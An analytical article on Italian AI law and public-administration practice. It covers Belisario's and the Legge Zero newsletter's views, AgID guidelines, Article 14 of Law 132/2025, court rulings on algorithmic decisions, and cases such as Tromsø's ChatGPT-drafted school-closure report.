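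Even accurate growth figures wouldn't show that the bill took too long. For example, a rule that a judge must make the decision doesn't become obsolete because more people use chatbots. The AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to publication. Legge Zero had also asked in 2024 for a broad debate, which takes time. Issue 80 recognises this tension and asks whether lawmakers need techniques as innovative as the technology, but doesn't propose any.

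Butti replied to the law's critics that Italy had become the first EU country with a national law fully in line with the AI Act. He told Da Rold, in *Butti*, that complaints about red tape made him smile, because such a powerful technology needed boundaries. Issue 22 of Legge Zero had already questioned whether Italy was first, pointing out that Spain had legislated for an AI agency and Germany for self-driving vehicles. Butti's claim is narrower, since neither of those was a general AI law, but it is little evidence of whether Italian offices can apply the Italian law.

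### "Without that, no law can really work"

Belisario told Sandonnini that the world of work was unprepared, and not only because of the twelve measures and the missing money. He said the central question was AI literacy, and "without that, no law can really work".

As an example, he cited the law's disclosure duties, which he said require companies, professionals and public administrations to declare which AI systems they use and how (Articles 11, 13 and 14). He considered these principles necessary, but asked whether everyone who already used AI could understand its features and risks well enough to provide "real (and not bureaucratic) transparency". His summary slightly oversimplifies the duty on public bodies. Article 14 requires them to make the system's workings knowable and its use traceable, but does not prescribe a particular declaration.

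Movimento Forense, a lawyers' association quoted in the same article, wanted Parliament to repeal the duty of professionals to explain their AI systems to clients, because it expected professionals to hand out useless standard notices. Belisario shared the fear of empty formalities but wanted to keep the duty and teach people how to meet it. He called on institutions, professional bodies, trade associations and the media to speed up training. He mentioned that courts had penalised lawyers who relied on AI "hallucinations", plausible statements that a model has made up. He said that even a good law could be worse than none if it stayed unimplemented and created formal obligations without giving people the means to meet them.

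The argument is persuasive for disclosure. An official who doesn't know that a chatbot can invent a legal provision may tell residents that the office uses AI, but can't warn them what to check. The argument is less persuasive for the law as a whole. Prosecutors can charge someone who spreads a harmful deepfake whether or not the public understands the software, and ACN could act against an unlawful system before every employee has taken a course. Belisario's firm also sells such courses, and he gave no evidence of how much compliance would improve with training. He also didn't say who should pay for it, and a municipality with no new money would have to cut other spending.

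## How does he think public offices should use AI?

In Belisario's texts, most of them co-written, AI has a supporting role in public offices. It can sort requests, draft documents and answer routine questions, but officials have to check the results and take responsibility for decisions. Staff also need rules and training. The earliest of these texts is a joint white paper from March 2018.

### The 2018 white paper

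Belisario was one of 30 members of the group that coordinated AgID's *Libro Bianco sull'Intelligenza Artificiale al servizio del cittadino* (2018), a white paper on AI in public services. The group included other lawyers, such as Eugenio Prosperetti and Giuseppe Vaciago, and the credits do not show who wrote which chapter, so the recommendations can be attributed only to the task force as a whole.

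Italian public bodies must give reasons for their decisions, which is harder when software produces part of the reasoning. The task force wanted them to explain that part too, identify the data behind it and make sure the official in charge knew how the system had processed the data. Citizens should be able to follow the system's steps well enough to notice an error and ask for a correction.

The task force also advised offices to compare the AI products on the market before deciding to sign a contract, and to spell out in the tender what the AI must do to comply with the law. An office that doesn't ask for records or explanations in the tender may find it hard to get them later.

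The task force mostly asked questions about responsibility, and did not decide whether the maker, the owner or the user of a system should be liable for harm. It warned that decision-makers might blame algorithms for their own errors, and wrote that AI should support decisions but never replace human judgement. Parliament adopted a similar rule in 2025.

The task force's boldest recommendation was that public bodies publish the results of AI processing of public data, including intermediate results such as a neural network's parameters, the numbers the system adjusts as it learns. Outsiders could then reproduce and check the process. The recommendation had exceptions for privacy and security but none for trade secrets, although AgID acknowledged elsewhere in the white paper that open algorithms could conflict with their creators' copyright. Parameters would explain very little to someone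 whose subsidy application had failed, though they may help a researcher.

The task force thought promises of efficiency or tax cuts could mislead people, because good systems need a lot of spending on development, maintenance, checks and training. It advised offices to start with a small pilot.

### Quick gains and personal accounts

Seven years later, the newsletter Legge Zero was more optimistic about how soon the benefits would arrive. *Saper scrivere un prompt (non basta)* (issue 62, February 2025) argues that if any sector can benefit from AI immediately, it is the public sector, an idea the newsletter had already discussed in issue 9. Its main example is Pair, a platform of AI tools for civil servants in Singapore, which has reportedly saved staff 46% of the time they spent on the most routine tasks. It does not explain how the saving was measured.

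The 2018 white paper gives a comparable Italian example from the city of Trento, which added software that simplified the language of some online services. An initial evaluation found that people completed applications in half the time. Gains of this size are plausible for narrow, repetitive work, but they are a poor guide to tasks in which an official has to check every sentence the software writes.

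*Errore e pregiudizio*, issue 20 of the newsletter Legge Zero, also sees a case for public offices to start with internal AI tools for staff. It describes MyCity, a New York City chatbot that told businesses they could refuse cash and gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour when it was $16, and concludes that public bodies must ensure their chatbots are reliable. Starting with internal tools makes sense if employees catch mistakes before they reach the public.

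But many employees already use AI on their own initiative. According to issue 62, they often do so without instructions or internal rules, and sometimes through personal accounts. Legge Zero gives no figures for how common this is. If a social worker pastes a family's file into a personal chatbot account, for example, the municipality may never learn that the data has left its systems. Belisario discussed the same habit under his own name in the StartupItalia conversation on shadow AI.

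Issue 92 of Legge Zero, *Il diritto di sapere (anche quello che risponde ChatGPT)*, shows that internal use can go badly wrong too. In February 2025 the Norwegian city of Tromsø justified closing some schools and nurseries with a 120-page report. Residents checked the bibliography and found that only 7 of its 18 references were real. Journalists later obtained the staff's ChatGPT conversations and found that the chatbot had written some of the most important pages entirely. The project leader had told the chatbot that no further quality control was necessary. The executive in charge resigned, and the city temporarily suspended the closures.

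The newsletter exaggerates when it claims that AI decided to close the schools. By its own account, the municipality made the decision and used ChatGPT to write much of the justification. A ban on fully automated decisions would not have prevented this, but a colleague checking the references might have.

### Rules, training and someone in charge

Legge Zero argues that public offices must do more than buy licences for AI tools and hand them out to staff. Internal rules are the most direct way to deal with employees using personal accounts. They can specify which tools employees may use, which data they must never enter and which documents need a second reader.

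Some Italian administrations have started to write such rules. Meola (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale negli enti locali*, examines a directive from the secretary general of a metropolitan authority and treats internal control of AI tools as a problem to solve before offices build them into their work. The autonomous province of Trento drafted a regulation on AI in its administrative work, and the Garante gave it a favourable opinion with conditions on 7 October 2026, according to imgpress' *Intelligenza artificiale nella Pubblica Amministrazione. Sì condizionato alla Provincia autonoma di Trento* (2026). A village with a handful of employees will probably do better with ready-made rules, since even a province with its own legal staff needed corrections.

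Training deals with errors that rules cannot prevent. An official can use the approved chatbot, enter no personal data and still mistake a court ruling it invented for a real one. Issue 62 begins by explaining that a good prompt, the instruction a user types, sets a clear goal, gives context and specifies the form of the answer. As its title indicates, the issue does not treat this skill as enough. It highlights AgID's distinction between awareness, which means knowing that AI exists and affects daily work, and AI literacy, which means understanding how and why it does so.

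The newsletter argues less strongly for putting an officer in charge of AI. Issue 62 does not call for one, although it summarises British government advice that a qualified person should review and approve AI results at critical points. The team sells a course for public-sector chief AI officers, which suggests it sees a need for the role. Such an officer could keep a list of the tools in use and stop a risky project when the IT, legal and privacy offices have each left it to the others. In a small town hall, the job would probably go to the municipal secretary, who already holds most of the other roles of this kind.

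### AgID's guidelines

AgID's national guidelines on these matters are now final. A working group that included ACN and the anti-corruption authority produced the draft, *Bozza di linee guida per l'adozione di IA nella pubblica amministrazione* (AgID, 2025). The public consultation ran from 18 February to 20 March 2025 (AgID, *Intelligenza Artificiale*, 2025). Before adopting guidelines, AgID must also consult the relevant administrations and, where personal data is involved, the Garante. It published the final text with Determination 169 of 9 November 2026, according to Maci's *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA, ecco le linee guida AgID* (2026).

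Under the final guidelines, public bodies should include their AI strategy in the PIAO, their plan for objectives, staffing and organisation. Meta (2026) explains in *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA* that they must also define responsibilities, measure results and train staff. Other requirements concern data quality, security and the ability to change supplier. Maci also lists risk classification. The guidelines apply to schools too, according to Tecnica della Scuola's *Intelligenza artificiale nelle PA. Pubblicate le Linee guida AgID*.

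The newsletter's assessment in issue 62 concerns the February 2025 draft. It applied to ministries, regions, municipalities and schools, and also to publicly controlled companies and, for their activities of public interest, to firms that run public services. AgID separated compulsory instructions from recommendations and divided the life of an AI system into seven stages. For a municipal chatbot, they would work roughly like this:

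1. The municipality decides what the chatbot is for.
2. It collects the documents the chatbot will use.
3. The supplier builds or adapts the model.
4. Staff and supplier test the answers.
5. The municipality connects the chatbot to its website.
6. Staff monitor it for errors and bias.
7. When the municipality no longer needs the chatbot, it shuts it down safely and deals with the remaining data.

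Legge Zero called the draft very interesting but long and complex. With its annexes, it had 119 pages, one more than a British government playbook from the same week. Legge Zero found it paradoxical that governments want AI to simplify administration when the rules for using it responsibly may be too hard for small and medium-sized bodies to manage. Issue 80 raised this concern again four months later.

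The burden is somewhat smaller than the page count suggests, because part of the draft restated the AI Act and existing technical standards, and a municipality that buys a finished product can leave most of the stage on training models to its supplier. But AgID's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) announced a consultation, opened in March 2026, on two more sets of draft guidelines, one on developing AI and one on buying it. A town hall that wants a single chatbot may have to study the guidelines on adoption and purchasing as well as the AI Act and the GDPR, with no new money for the work.

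The newsletter calls for rules that are easy to understand and apply, but does not identify any requirement that AgID should drop. Bodies with fewer than 50 employees already prepare a simplified PIAO, which is a precedent for lighter requirements. Examples could also help, because a small office could copy one more easily than apply a list of principles. AgID (2025) listed at least 20 in its slides on the draft, including support for tenders and more accessible documents.

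The research foundation Astrid also criticized AgID, objecting that it had consulted the public on a finished text instead of collecting ideas before drafting, which could discourage participation (Fondazione Astrid's *Sulle Linee Guida per l'adozione di IA nella pubblica amministrazione*). AgID might have learned from an earlier consultation what small municipalities could realistically do. Barberio (2025), in *La pubblica amministrazione, tra piani triennali e strategie*, saw a risk that public administration would have no real governance of AI despite AgID's plans and strategies. This is compatible with the newsletter's complaint, since an office can have many guidelines and still not know which chatbots its employees use.

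### Who makes the decision?

Italian courts dealt with automated decisions before ChatGPT existed. In 2015, an algorithm assigned thousands of teachers to schools under a national hiring plan. Some ended up in distant provinces while colleagues with lower rankings got better posts. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, upheld an appeal by a group of these teachers. It held that the procedure was defective simply because it was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts.

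The court saw clear advantages in using software for large, standardised procedures, and in judgment 8472 of December 2019 it accepted that algorithms could also help with decisions that leave officials some discretion. But it set three requirements, which Belisario and Ricciulli later took up in their chapter: knowability, non-exclusivity (an official can check and overrule the result) and non-discrimination.

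Knowability covers more than the algorithm's existence. The office must be able to explain, in terms that a citizen and a judge can understand, who designed the algorithm, how they developed it, which priorities it applies and which data it uses.

Article 14 of Law 132/2025 writes much of this into law. Public bodies may use AI to work faster and improve services, but they must let the people concerned know how it works and keep its use traceable. AI can only support the official, who makes the decision and is solely responsible for the outcome. The article also requires technical, organisational and training measures, so internal rules and courses are now a legal obligation as well as good practice.

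Article 14 seems stricter than the 2019 judgments because it requires an official to make the decision. An office could perhaps satisfy the court if software made the decision and an official was able to overturn it. But Article 14 is also narrower, because it applies only to AI. The AI Act's definition of AI, which the Italian law adopts, does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The program that assigned the teachers may well have been of this kind, so the case law still matters for much of the software in public offices.

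Neither the judgments nor Article 14 can guarantee that an official really thinks about the case. Issue 62 describes how the British Home Office uses AI to help manage immigration cases, including removals. Officials who reject a recommendation have to write a detailed explanation, so accepting it is easier. Campaigners fear that the system therefore makes the decisions in practice, and migrants do not know that an algorithm is involved, which makes decisions harder to challenge. An Italian official with hundreds of files and a deadline would be tempted to accept recommendations too, even with full legal responsibility. Offices would have to give officials time to disagree and check a sample of accepted recommendations as well as the rejected ones.

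### From source code to chat records

The 2018 task force believed that citizens must always have access to an algorithm that a public body uses in its administrative work. It relied on a 2017 judgment in which the regional administrative court in Rome ordered the education ministry to give a teachers' union the source code of software that handled transfers between provinces. In December 2019 the Council of State added that companies accept transparency when they supply such tools to public authorities, so they cannot rely on confidentiality to keep the algorithm secret.

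This was a group's position, so it does not show how far Belisario himself would take access to source code. His chapter with Ricciulli deals with knowability, which is a different requirement because an office can publish code that nobody affected by it can read, or explain a decision clearly without publishing any code. Marchetti and Rangone still list access to algorithms as an open question in *Intelligenza artificiale e PA*.

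Source code would be of little use with ChatGPT anyway, because the municipality does not have it and it would not show why the model gave a particular answer. The conversations are more informative. In Tromsø, the municipality refused to release the chats because it considered them internal electronic traces, not documents. The county governor's office classed them as administrative documents, so the journalists received 673 pages. ChatGPT wrote most of the text, and employees often added little more than "ok" or "good, continue".

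Legge Zero notes that Italy has had a similar right of access to information since 2016, which applies whether or not a system is high-risk. But the Norwegian decision does not bind Italian authorities, and the Italian right covers documents that the administration holds. If an employee used a personal account, the office may have no record to release. This is another reason to give staff an approved tool that saves their conversations.

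Issue 92 also describes a municipal official at a training session who used to copy good resolutions from other municipalities and now drafts them with ChatGPT and checks them. He asked why, if he is still responsible, he should have to tell the municipal secretary, or even residents, where the text came from. The issue's writer is a lawyer who teaches public employees, which fits Belisario but also some of his colleagues.

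The writer answers that it is harder to trace what an AI answer is based on, that false statements in it are worded as confidently as true ones, and that polished text gives the impression that someone has checked it. The last two points are mainly reasons to check the draft carefully, which the official says he does. The first is a better reason for disclosure. When the official copied from another municipality, a colleague could find the original and compare the two. To trace a ChatGPT draft, the colleague has to know that he used ChatGPT and needs to see the conversation.
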